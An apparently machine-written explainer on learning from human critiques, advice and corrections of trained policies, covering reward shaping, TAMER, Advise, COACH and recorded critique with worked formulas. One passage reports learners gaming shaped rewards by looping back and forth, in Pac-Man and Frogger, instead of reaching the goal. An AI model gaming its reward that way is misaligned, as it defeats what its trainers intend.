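# Human critiques and advice as feedback on trained policies

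## What critiques and advice on a trained policy are

Human critiques and advice are remarks meant to improve the behaviour of a system that already performs a task. The system may be a robot, a language model or a program that plays a video game. Someone watches it work, or reads what it wrote, and marks what was good or bad or says what it should have done. Engineers then retrain the system on those remarks.

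The idea is almost as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace it to John McCarthy's 1959 description of an "Advice Taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things. The designers of the first working system of this kind, from 1981, wrote its advice in advance, encoding the concepts, rules and heuristics of a card game in the programming language LISP. People give feedback on a trained policy later, once they have some behaviour to comment on.

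### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) describes it as a mapping from the situation a robot perceives to the behaviour it should produce. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. Given a situation s, called a state, the policy π assigns each available action a a probability π(s, a). For a delivery robot that drives down a corridor and has to turn through an open door, the state might be a camera image and the robot's current speed, and the actions are steering commands. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

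A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task, from start to finish. A reward is a number that scores an outcome or a single step, such as +1 when the robot gets through the door and −1 when it hits the frame.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a policy from rewards. The system acts, collects rewards, and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward over the long run. It considers the long run because the benefit of a good action often comes later. For example, a robot that slows down before a doorway loses a second immediately and benefits only when it gets through without a scrape. Learning algorithms therefore add up the rewards that follow an action, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

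*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard quantities based on this sum. The value V(s) is the total that the system can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than what the current policy would do on average in the same state. If the robot habitually turns far too late, a slightly earlier turn can have a positive advantage even though it is still too late.

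All this assumes that somebody has written down the rewards. That is easy for a board game, where the rules determine who wins. It is much harder for a task like driving through doors without alarming the people behind them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. People who could never write such a function can often still recognise good driving, so their remarks can replace a missing reward or supplement an incomplete one.

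### The feedback loop

The policy makes an attempt, a person reacts to it, an algorithm changes the policy based on that reaction, and the cycle repeats with the changed policy.

A person's reaction has to be translated before it can change the policy. Metz and colleagues separate the raw signal, which may be a button press, a spoken sentence or a push against a robot's arm, from the target, the piece of behaviour that the signal concerns. An algorithm has to pair the target with a value from which the system can learn. This is trivial for a button press, but a sentence requires a further model. The simplest they mention is a sentiment classifier, which turns a remark into −1, 0 or +1 and discards everything else in it. Researchers have interpreted "good" and "bad" as several different quantities. Engineers may use the feedback to change the policy directly, or they may first train a proxy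 reward model, which predicts the person's judgement, and let the policy learn from its scores.

Then the policy has to run again, because a changed policy gets into different situations and makes different mistakes. A robot that has stopped hitting the far side of the door frame may begin to clip the near side, which the previous round of feedback doesn't cover.

The cycle can be fast or slow. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) presents a robot method in which the policy outputs an action at every step, a human teacher occasionally corrects a poor one, and the corrections accumulate while the policy updates. Najar and Chetouani point out that the teacher can also work from recordings, although each remark must still refer to a particular moment. The cycle is usually slower still for language models, because annotators, people whose job is to judge a system's outputs for training, work through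 large batches of answers before anyone retrains the model.

Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that a system requests. A user who presses an optional thumbs-down button probably feels strongly about the answer, so volunteered ratings are a poor sample of what users think in general.

Feedback can correct a single answer or change the policy itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organized mainly around this distinction. If a user tells a chatbot that its third step contains an error, the chatbot may give a better answer, but the model will be the same for the next user. The policy learns only if the comment enters the training data and alters the model's weights (the numbers inside the network), and with them all later answers.

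### Critique, advice and correction

Suppose the delivery robot drives well along the corridor, but turns too late at the door and scrapes the frame. A person watching might say "good until the turn". That is a critique, a judgement of what the policy did. It identifies where the policy went wrong but not what it should have done instead. The robot could have turned sooner, slowed down or swung wide first, and the learner has to find out by trial which of these would please the critic.

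"Turn earlier" is advice, meaning a statement of what the policy should do instead. It rules out most of the alternatives and implies a critique, that the policy turned too late. It doesn't specify how much earlier to turn, and a person or a system still has to convert the words into steering commands.

The person might instead take hold of the robot and steer it through the door. This is a correction, advice that someone gives by changing the action or output itself. For a language model, the equivalent is an edit to its text. A correction doesn't need to be translated from words into actions, because the robot's log already contains the steering angle throughout the turn. But the log doesn't include the reason for the correction, so it looks the same whether the person turned early to clear the door frame or to avoid a colleague standing behind it.

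In robotics, a person can correct a robot by replacing its command entirely or by adjusting it, for example by steering a little more to the left than the robot intended. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of methods by which people teach robots while the robots act, compares both kinds of correction with critique. A critic needs no skill at the task, only the ability to judge how well it went. Someone who has never driven the delivery robot can tell that it hit the door, even if they might have hit it too. But a robot that receives only critique must explore to find better actions, which takes more data and can be dangerous with a physical machine. A correction guides the robot directly, but depends heavily on how good the teacher is.

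Researchers use "critique", "advice" and "feedback" inconsistently. Some treat critique as a type of advice. Najar and Chetouani, for example, define advice as any teaching signal that a person can communicate without executing the task, which includes both "good until the turn" and "turn earlier". "Feedback" alone means marks of good and bad in some papers and corrections in others. The person's intent is a sounder guide than the label. Metz and colleagues separate remarks that evaluate behaviour from remarks that instruct, which puts critique in the first group and advice and correction in the second.

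### How demonstrations and preferences differ

In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the system records the situations and actions. The policy does not need to have attempted anything yet. A demonstrator would drive the robot down the corridor and through the door from the start, perhaps before it had ever moved by itself.

Steering a robot by hand during a failed turn can look much like giving a demonstration, but it produces different data. A competent driver never overshoots the door and ends up facing the frame at a bad angle, so a set of good demonstrations contains no example of how to recover. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a policy learns only by imitation, a small error takes the system into situations that its training data do not cover, where it makes further errors and deviates even more. A correction supplies an action for the situation that the policy's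 own mistake produced.

The line between demonstrations and corrections is not sharp. In the 2011 algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Zhang and colleagues count the expert's labels as demonstrations, but the labels could just as well count as corrections, since they respond to the policy's own behaviour. Few people would have the patience to label every step. In a later variant, HG-DAgger (2019), the human watches and decides when to take over.

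Demonstrations also require a person who can do the task, and a policy that only imitates may inherit that person's limits. Zhang and colleagues compare someone giving feedback to a sports coach, who cannot match a professional athlete's performance but can still help the athlete improve by commenting on it.

A pairwise preference asks less. The person watches two attempts and states which is better. The usual model of such choices, in a form that Christiano and colleagues introduced for deep reinforcement learning in 2017, makes the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B depend on the total reward of each:

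P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A is the sum of the rewards over all the steps of A, R_B is the same sum for B, and exp is the exponential function. The probability is one half if the totals are equal, and it approaches 1 as R_A exceeds R_B by more. Because only the totals enter the formula, a preference for the run without the scrape is equally consistent with a reward that punishes late turns and one that punishes a wobble in the corridor that happened to occur in the other run. The learner needs many comparisons, between attempts that differ in different ways, to tell these explanations apart. The critique "good until the turn" identifies the turn as the problem directly.

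A correction can serve as a comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the corrected trajectory as one the person prefers to the robot's own. If the person changed only the turn, the two trajectories differ only there, so this preference, unlike an ordinary one, identifies which part of the robot's trajectory the person wanted to change.

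### Two scales of granularity

Granularity is how small a part of the behaviour a piece of feedback refers to, and how much information it gives about that part. Metz and colleagues treat these two scales as separate dimensions of feedback.

On the scale of coverage, a remark may concern a single step, a stretch of several steps, a whole attempt or the system's behaviour in general. For a language model the corresponding units are a word, a sentence or step of reasoning, a complete answer, and the way the model writes overall. On the scale of content, the poorest feedback is a mark with two possible values. A score from one to ten allows more, and a written sentence or a physical push allows a practically unlimited number of different messages. Possible remarks about the robot at the door fall at quite different points:

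| Feedback | Behaviour it covers | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down after the run | Whole attempt | A mark |
| "Six out of ten" | Whole attempt | A score |
| "Good until the turn" | The stretch before the door | A mark, plus the point where it ceases to apply |
| "Turn earlier" | The turn, a short stretch | A sentence with a direction but no amount |
| Steering by hand | Every step of the turn | An exact action for each step |
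| "Always slow down before doorways" | All attempts | A sentence that states a rule |

Even "good until the turn" is vague about where the bad stretch ends. It implies that the turn was bad, but the robot may have driven well once it was through the door.

Chernova and Thomaz note that when a person labels a whole trajectory as a failure, perhaps only part of it was responsible. A thumbs down for the run through the door counts against the careful driving in the corridor as much as against the turn. An algorithm can partly correct this over many runs, since good corridor driving will also appear in runs that earn a thumbs up, but it needs more runs and more judgements to do so.

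Simple marks can convey a lot of information if they cover many steps. A mark with two values carries at most one bit, and a ten-point score at most about 3.3 bits. Someone who marks each of 200 steps as good or bad can therefore convey up to 200 bits, far more than a single score for the whole run, but has to make 200 judgements. A paragraph about an entire attempt may contain a lot of information that the training method cannot use. Tayal and colleagues arrange methods for training language models by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep the full written critique to those that reduce it to a single number.

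### Sources of error

People make mistakes when they judge behaviour. In the data for *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method that learns from live human scores, evaluators gave very different scores to nearly identical moments of behaviour. People also disagree with one another. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owners want the same book on different shelves. Critics also miss some faults, either because they have poor eyesight, another of Metz and colleagues' examples, or because they do not know how to check the part of the work that contains the error.

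## What a judgement of "good" or "bad" tells the learner

A person watches a delivery robot approach a door and presses a button marked "good" as it starts to turn. The log records the situation, the action and the mark, but the algorithm's designer has to decide what the person meant before the algorithm can use the mark. Researchers have tried three interpretations. The mark could be a reward for the robot to maximize. It could label turning as the right action in that situation. Or it could be a comparison, meaning that this turn was better than what the robot usually does.

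How the learner interprets a judgement hardly matters after a single press of "good", since each interpretation makes the robot more likely to turn in the same place. It matters once judgements accumulate, especially if some are mistaken or the robot has improved since they were given.

### Marks as rewards

The oldest approach feeds the marks into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. "Good" becomes a positive number and "bad" a negative one, and if the task already has a reward, the algorithm adds the two. Researchers call this reward shaping. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), tested a version in which the learner receives

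R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a)

Here R is the task's own reward, H is the number stored for the marks on action a in state s, and B is a weight that grows with each new mark and decays otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which a teacher's marks, worth +0.5 or −0.5, were the only rewards. The system learned useful policies as long as the marks were consistent, and worse ones when they were inconsistent.

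Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, so a robot can score more by repeating rewarded steps than by reaching its goal. Suppose the door is four steps ahead, and the teacher gives +1 for every step towards it and nothing for a step back. A robot that goes straight through the door collects 4. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back collects +1 on every second step, or 50 in 100 steps. Discounting later rewards doesn't help much. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth about 3.9 and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 50. In an open hall, the same teacher would reward the robot for walking in circles, because part of every lap brings it closer to the door.

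A learner can't gain by stepping back and forth if each step back loses as much reward as a step forward earns. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that, more generally, extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, Φ is a score that depends only on the situation, s is the situation before the step and s′ the one after. Apart from discounting, going round a loop then earns nothing. Human judgements of "good" and "bad" rarely follow this rule. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues explain that if these judgements are treated as rewards, the blame for an action that creates a problem has to exceed all the praise for the good actions that later limit the damage. They also cite earlier findings that people give more praise than blame, and stop praising once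 a learner seems to have mastered the task.

Griffith and colleagues saw loops in their own experiments. In Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road, the learner could get stuck in a loop whenever a mark was worth more than 1 point, even though crossing the road was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the learner went back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close enough to chase it away.

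Knox and Stone (2008) removed the incentive in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) by making the learner consider only the next mark. The algorithm trains a model Ĥ(s, a), in effect a small proxy reward model, to predict the mark the teacher would give each action. At every step the learner takes the action with the highest prediction. For the robot in the corridor, Ĥ is about 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the robot keeps going forward.

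When a new mark h arrives, the algorithm computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and shifts the model by a fraction of it. If the teacher gives no mark, the model stays the same, because the teacher may have stopped watching. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, justify the short horizon by arguing that an attentive teacher can consider an action's long-term effects before marking it, so the learner doesn't have to work them out again. In the 2008 experiments, people trained a program to play Tetris, and by its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average. The best programs that learned without a teacher took about ten times as long. A 2018 version, Deep TAMER, used neural networks to learn an Atari bowling game from screen images, and Zhang and colleagues note that its policies ended up playing better than the people who had trained them.

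Zhang and colleagues class the teacher's marks as estimates of the action value Q under the policy the teacher has in mind, because the teacher takes the future into account when giving them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead classes TAMER among methods that replace the task's reward. The two classifications differ mostly in name, since a learner that looks only one step ahead treats a reward and a value alike. According to that review, the main theoretical contribution of this line of research is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

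Engineers still use such judgements as rewards. *Pref-GUIDE* builds on GUIDE, a 2024 method that gives the learner a person's live scores as frequent rewards and did well on difficult visual tasks. Continuous scoring avoids part of the problem in the corridor, because the teacher also scores the backward steps.

### Marks as labels on actions

Griffith and colleagues proposed skipping the conversion into rewards. In their algorithm, Advise, the learner treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is correct and weighs this evidence by the teacher's reliability. Reliability is measured by the consistency C, the probability that the teacher's judgement is correct. C is 1 for a teacher who is always right and 0.5 for one who is right no more often than chance.

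The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone has marked the action, assume that it is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, each mark says "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, the two probabilities change places. Suppose the teacher has marked the action "right" m times and "wrong" n times. The probability of getting these marks is proportional to

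- Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ if the action is right
- (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ if the action is wrong

The probability that the action is right is the first expression divided by the sum of both. Dividing top and bottom by Cⁿ(1 − C)ⁿ leaves only the difference d = m − n:

P(right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Twelve marks of "right" and ten of "wrong" therefore count for exactly as much as two marks of "right" and none of "wrong".

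With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the action is right, each mark raises d by 1 with probability 0.8 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.2, so d grows by 0.6 per mark on average and takes about 3.3 marks to reach 2. At C = 0.55, the same certainty requires d = 14, and d grows by only 0.1 per mark on average. A teacher who is right 55% of the time therefore has to give about 140 marks to a single action in a single situation, roughly forty times as many as a teacher who is right 80% of the time.

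Advise also learns from the task's reward. It assumes that each situation has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against the others. It converts the marks into a policy, π_F, multiplies this by π_R, the policy learned from rewards, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that, based on rewards alone, the robot would drive straight on with probability 0.7 and turn with probability 0.3. Two marks of "right" for the turn, at C = 0.8, give driving straight on a weight of 0.04 and turning a weight of 0.64. After multiplication and rescaling, the robot turns with a probability of about 0.87. If C were close to 0.5, the marks would hardly affect the result.

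Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, on 5 × 5 and 4 × 4 grids. To simulate a teacher, a person wrote down the best action for every situation beforehand, and a program marked the learner's actions against this list, with a set frequency and a set share of errors. The table gives the gain in reward over 300 games, relative to the maximum possible reward. Zero means the learner did no better than it would have without a teacher.

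| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Marks one action in ten, always correct | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Marks half of the actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Marks every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

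(The paper's own results table swaps the settings of the second and fourth rows in its header. The rows here follow its text and learning curves.)

In the last row, Advise gains practically nothing from a teacher who is right 55% of the time, which fits the figure of 140 marks. But it also loses practically nothing, while reward shaping does much worse in Pac-Man than learning without any teacher. However, the experimenters gave Advise the true value of C in every condition, but tuned the other methods for the perfect teacher and then left their settings alone. In a separate test they varied the size of the reward that another method attached to each mark. In Pac-Man a large reward worked well at C = 0.8 and badly at C = 0.55, so choosing the reward size also requires knowing how reliable the teacher is. That method's settings also depend on the size of the game. On a larger Frogger grid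 with four cars, Advise still sped up learning, while the other methods, with their settings unchanged, had almost no effect.

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the teacher was right 80% of the time and C was set to 55%, Advise learned about as slowly as it did without a teacher. Setting C to 100% made it learn faster in these two games, but they warn that overestimating C can leave the learner with a worse policy, especially when marks are rare.

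Two years later, Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers mark the moves in videos of Pac-Man games, so the feedback was on recorded behaviour rather than live training. Each set of marks then guided a learner through 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7. On one board the learner averaged 426 points without marks, 444 with marks from a simulated teacher and 462 with marks from people. On the other board the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

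The people probably did better because the simulated teacher had only one winning policy and marked any departure from it as wrong, even a move that belonged to another winning policy. The people could approve of several good strategies, and this version of Advise could use their approval because it judged each action separately. The 2013 experiments avoided this problem because Griffith and colleagues had added a small penalty to every alternative best action, so that only one remained.

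The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even when the experimenters had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may be due more to the videos than to the people, since the moves shown were better than random ones, and Cederborg and colleagues found that marking every move "good" also worked better than marking every move "bad".

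### Marks as comparisons with usual behaviour

Advise and the basic form of TAMER both assume that an action deserves the same mark whenever it occurs. But Knox and Stone already suspected in 2009 that teachers raise their standards as a learner improves, though they had not tested this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing a green area. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight through the green area, the alright dog took a detour around it, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants scored every step on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to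 praise and treats.

The dog did not actually learn. It behaved as announced for two runs, and in the third run every dog took the detour. The first step of that run was the same for everyone, but its average score was positive only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. People who had been watching a bad dog gave it +9.8, while those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good dog −10.8.

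MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a mark resembles the advantage, which also depends on what the learner usually does, but their data fit this only loosely. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, so its teachers should have given neutral scores, and the good dog that got worse should have received the most negative scores. Instead, both dogs received negative scores, with no significant difference between them. The experiment clearly shows that marks depend on the learner's past behaviour, but not that people compute anything as exact as an advantage. It also covers only one step in one very simple task, and the participants had heard in advance how good their dog was.

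The algorithm they built on this idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the advantage of each action from rewards and use it to adjust the policy. COACH puts the teacher's mark f in its place. After action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the robot collecting more marks on the actions it takes more often.

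Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of turning early at the door, and the robot turns early with a probability of 0.2. With α = 0.5, a mark of +1 for turning early raises this to about 0.27, and a mark of +4 raises it to about 0.55. Silence counts as f = 0 and changes nothing. This fits the theory, because an action that has become the robot's habit has an advantage close to zero, so a teacher can stop praising it once the robot has learned it. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the marks equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve.

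To work on a real robot, COACH had to allow for slow human reactions. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event, and the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH therefore applied each mark to the action taken six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. A +4 affected actions much further back than a +1 did. A teacher used COACH to train the robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball or driving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The teacher was one of the paper's authors, so the test shows how COACH performs with an expert teacher.

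An ordinary teacher has to guess the learner's usual behaviour from what they have seen. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this guess by showing evaluators two runs from the same situation. One run starts with the action being judged and then follows the current policy, while the other follows the current policy throughout. If most evaluators prefer the run with the chosen action, its advantage is probably positive. The algorithm needs these comparisons for every action in every situation after every change to the policy, with separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even a toy task with 50 situations and 7 actions would require 350 sets of comparisons per round.

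### An action praised in week one and blamed in week three

Suppose the delivery robot can turn too late and scrape the frame (worth 0), turn slightly late and squeeze through (worth 6), or turn at the right moment (worth 10). In week one the robot almost always scrapes the frame, so its expected value at the door is about 0. The slightly late turn has an advantage of +6, and the teacher praises it ten times. By week three the robot usually turns at the right moment, so its expected value is about 10. The same slightly late turn now has an advantage of −4, and the teacher blames it three times. Both judgements are correct, because each compares the turn with how the robot usually performs at that stage.

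A learner that treats the marks as rewards of +1 and −1 gets an average of (10 − 3) / 13, or about +0.54, and still assigns the slightly late turn a positive value. Worse, the teacher has probably stopped praising the right turn because the robot now makes it every time, so the better turn may receive no reward in week three.

TAMER copes better if its model follows recent marks. With an initial prediction of +1 and a step size of 0.2, three marks of −1 bring the prediction down to about 0.02. But following recent marks can also erase a correct lesson. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a TurtleBot to stand still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards, which added up to a high prediction. Later, when the robot correctly stood still in front of a ball and a cylinder, they gave it a single reward. Because this was less than TAMER had predicted, it lowered the prediction for standing still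 below that for driving forward, and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any positive mark makes the action more likely.

Advise counts the marks and ignores their order. If a teacher marks a slightly late turn "right" ten times, then adopts a higher standard and marks it "wrong" three times, the difference d is 7. When each mark has a probability C = 0.8 of being correct, the odds that the turn is right are 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1. Advise therefore treats the three "wrong" marks as mistakes, and the teacher would have to mark the turn "wrong" seven more times to bring the odds back to even.

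COACH handles this case correctly. It makes the slightly late turn more likely in week one and less likely in week three, without any memory of the earlier marks. But this works only if the teacher gives marks in the way COACH was designed for. A teacher who presses "good" only once the robot is through the door is rewarding an outcome. COACH would credit mainly the last few steps, while a method that treats the mark as a reward would gradually pass credit back to the turn. Zhang and colleagues report that in tests with synthetic feedback, an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the marks matched its assumption. They add that some teachers mostly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish.

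### Correct marks and frequent marks

The consistency arithmetic suggests that a few reliable marks are more useful than many unreliable ones. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, compared the two directly in a simulation of a robot that wipes a table. The teacher, another program already trained on the same task, gave advice about the next action instead of marks. The experimenters varied how often it gave advice and how often the advice was right.

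How often the teacher gave advice made little difference, but how often the advice was right mattered a great deal. Most of the improvement came between 80% and 95%. A learner whose teacher was right 75% or 80% of the time did about as well as a learner with no teacher, and at 95% it did almost as well as with perfect advice. When the teacher was right 75% of the time, more advice made the results slightly worse.

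A teacher who is right 80% of the time is still quite useful to Advise, because Advise collects marks on the same action until the errors cancel out. The table-wiping learner acted on each piece of advice immediately, and a single wrong action, such as reaching for an object with a full hand, could end the attempt with a penalty. If a task takes ten pieces of advice in a row, the chance that all are right is about 6% at a consistency of 0.75, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. With an unreliable teacher, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did better, because they ignored most of the mistakes.

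Studies of feedback frequency alone have reached conflicting results. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list some that recommend more feedback, others that found the gains did not justify the extra feedback, and one in which frequent feedback delayed learning. They then trained simulated robot arms with two to seven joints to reach a target. A simulated teacher gave negative feedback whenever the hand moved away from the target, and the arm undid that movement and tried another. They reproduced several of the conflicting findings by changing the task's difficulty, and found that the right amount of feedback changed as the learner improved. They concluded that no single frequency is best.

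Collecting many marks on the same action has a practical obstacle, which is that outside small games the same situation hardly ever occurs twice. A robot's camera almost never produces exactly the same image again, so a count of marks would never get beyond one. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, replaced the count with a neural network that estimates, for any situation, the probability y that each action is right. They call this Deep Policy Shaping. The network learns from marks on similar situations, and its training takes errors into account. For a mark of "right", it maximises

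C × y + (1 − C) × (1 − y)

which is the probability of seeing that mark if the estimate y is correct. At C = 0.8, a network that is sure an action is wrong still gives a probability of 0.2 to a mark of "right". A surprising mark therefore pulls the estimate only moderately, whereas ordinary training would treat it as an impossible event and change the network drastically.

They tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm, again with a simulated teacher. When all the marks were correct, Deep Policy Shaping scored 16% higher over the course of training than learning without a teacher, and 11% higher than a neural-network version of TAMER that also used the task's reward. With 75% correct marks, its lead was small and not statistically significant. With 60%, it was no better than learning alone, and the version of TAMER was significantly worse. As in Pac-Man, a learner that allowed for its teacher's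 unreliability avoided most of the harm but gained little. The experimenters had again supplied the true value of C.

### Mistakes that repeat

These experimenters made simulated teachers less reliable by adding random errors to their feedback. Griffith and colleagues explicitly assume that their teacher knows the right action and intends to communicate it, but that noise occasionally turns a "right" into a "wrong". Each mark also refers to the action just taken. Under these conditions, enough marks will identify the right action with certainty unless C is exactly 0.5.

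People also repeat mistakes that come from a misunderstanding. Cederborg and colleagues note in passing that someone who has misjudged a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. More feedback helps correct random errors, but it makes the effect of a repeated error worse. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that the robot should swing wide at one door, and calls it "right" every time. With C = 0.8, each mark multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong action by 4, so after ten marks Advise puts them at about a million to one. The task's own reward could overrule this only if it gave even stronger evidence against that action.

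A high average consistency can make this more dangerous. Suppose a teacher judges 95% of situations correctly and always misjudges the other 5%. Over all situations, the consistency C is 0.95, so the learner multiplies the odds by 19 for each mark. After three marks on a misjudged action, a learner that started at even odds puts them at nearly 7,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong judgement.

Some teachers in the table-wiping simulation had gaps of this kind. The highest-scoring program had specialised in the shorter of two ways to do the task and had never visited some of the situations on the longer one, so it had no basis for good advice there. A program that had explored both ways scored far lower, but its learners improved faster and reached a higher reward. The simulated teacher for the robot arms has a similar gap. It always marks moving away from the target as a mistake, although the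 arm may first have to do that to get around an obstacle. Harnack and colleagues limited its feedback to at most 99% of movements so that the arm couldn't get stuck.

A mistaken rule can do harm even when it sounds sensible. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that mastered a basic version of the video game Kangaroo without help. When the researchers added the rule that it should go up whenever it was on a ladder, learning became markedly worse. Because the rule applied on every ladder in every game, it misled the learner repeatedly, while a one-off mistake would have done so only once.

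One possible defence is to ask more than one person. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several teachers and estimates each one's C during training. The algorithm infers from all the marks which actions are probably right, checks how often each teacher agreed with those inferences, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This makes even a hostile teacher useful, because if their estimated C is 0.2, each "right" from them divides the odds that the action is right by 4. After every attempt, the learner requests marks only on the actions it is least certain about.

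In preliminary tests with simulated teachers, asking about uncertain actions sped up learning in most of the tasks, which were three small games and a simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes. But the method still gives each teacher a single value of C, so it cannot represent someone who is generally reliable but wrong about one door. And if all the teachers share a misconception, their agreement makes each look more reliable.

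## Critiquing recorded behaviour between rounds of practice

When a teacher gives live feedback to a robot as quick as the TurtleBot trained with COACH, every piece of feedback arrives several actions late. The delay also varies, which *DQN-TAMER* (2018) attributes to factors such as the person's concentration and the complexity of the situation. The paper reports that late feedback can harm a learner that treats it as immediate.

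Designers of live systems have found ways to handle the delay in human feedback. In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer hovers a mouse over a window to give a continuous score, and the algorithm shifts every score back by the same fixed amount of time. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions a system that pauses the learner after every step until the person has had time to respond. Pausing is easier in a simulation than with a moving robot.

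A recording largely removes the problem, because the critic can pause, scroll back, and mark exactly where a bad stretch begins and ends. The critic also knows how the run ended, so they can start at a failure, such as a scrape on a door frame, and work backwards to the turn that caused it. Marking the start and end of a stretch labels every action in it. At 30 actions per second, a clumsy two-second turn contains 60 actions, too many for a live teacher to mark one by one.

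A critic can comment on recorded behaviour without the robot having to get into the same situation again. Argall's thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*, calls this a key advantage for mobile robots, because returning to an exact position and speed is difficult and often impossible.

Recordings also allow more detailed scoring. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, describes reward sketching. The annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along a video's timeline to show how far the robot has got with its task. A small set of these curves trains a proxy reward model, which then scores a much larger collection of recordings.

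The drawback is that the policy doesn't change while the critic works. A live learner might stop turning late after a few marks, while a recorded one makes the same late turn at every door until the recording ends.

### Making bad examples look further away

*Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007) presents an early algorithm for critiques of this kind. A teacher first demonstrates the task, and the robot stores each situation with the action the teacher took. The policy is a nearest-neighbour rule. In a new situation, the robot finds the most similar stored situation and repeats the action stored with it.

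The robot then attempts the task, and the teacher flags the stretches that went badly. For every step in a flagged stretch, the algorithm looks up which stored example supplied the action. Each example i has a multiplier mᵢ, which starts at 1. When the robot compares a new situation with example i, it multiplies the real distance by mᵢ. A flag raises the multiplier of the example responsible:

mᵢ ← mᵢ + κ / dᵢ

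Here dᵢ is the distance between the flagged situation and the stored one, and κ is a small positive constant. The example now looks further away than it is, so the robot is more likely to use a different example.

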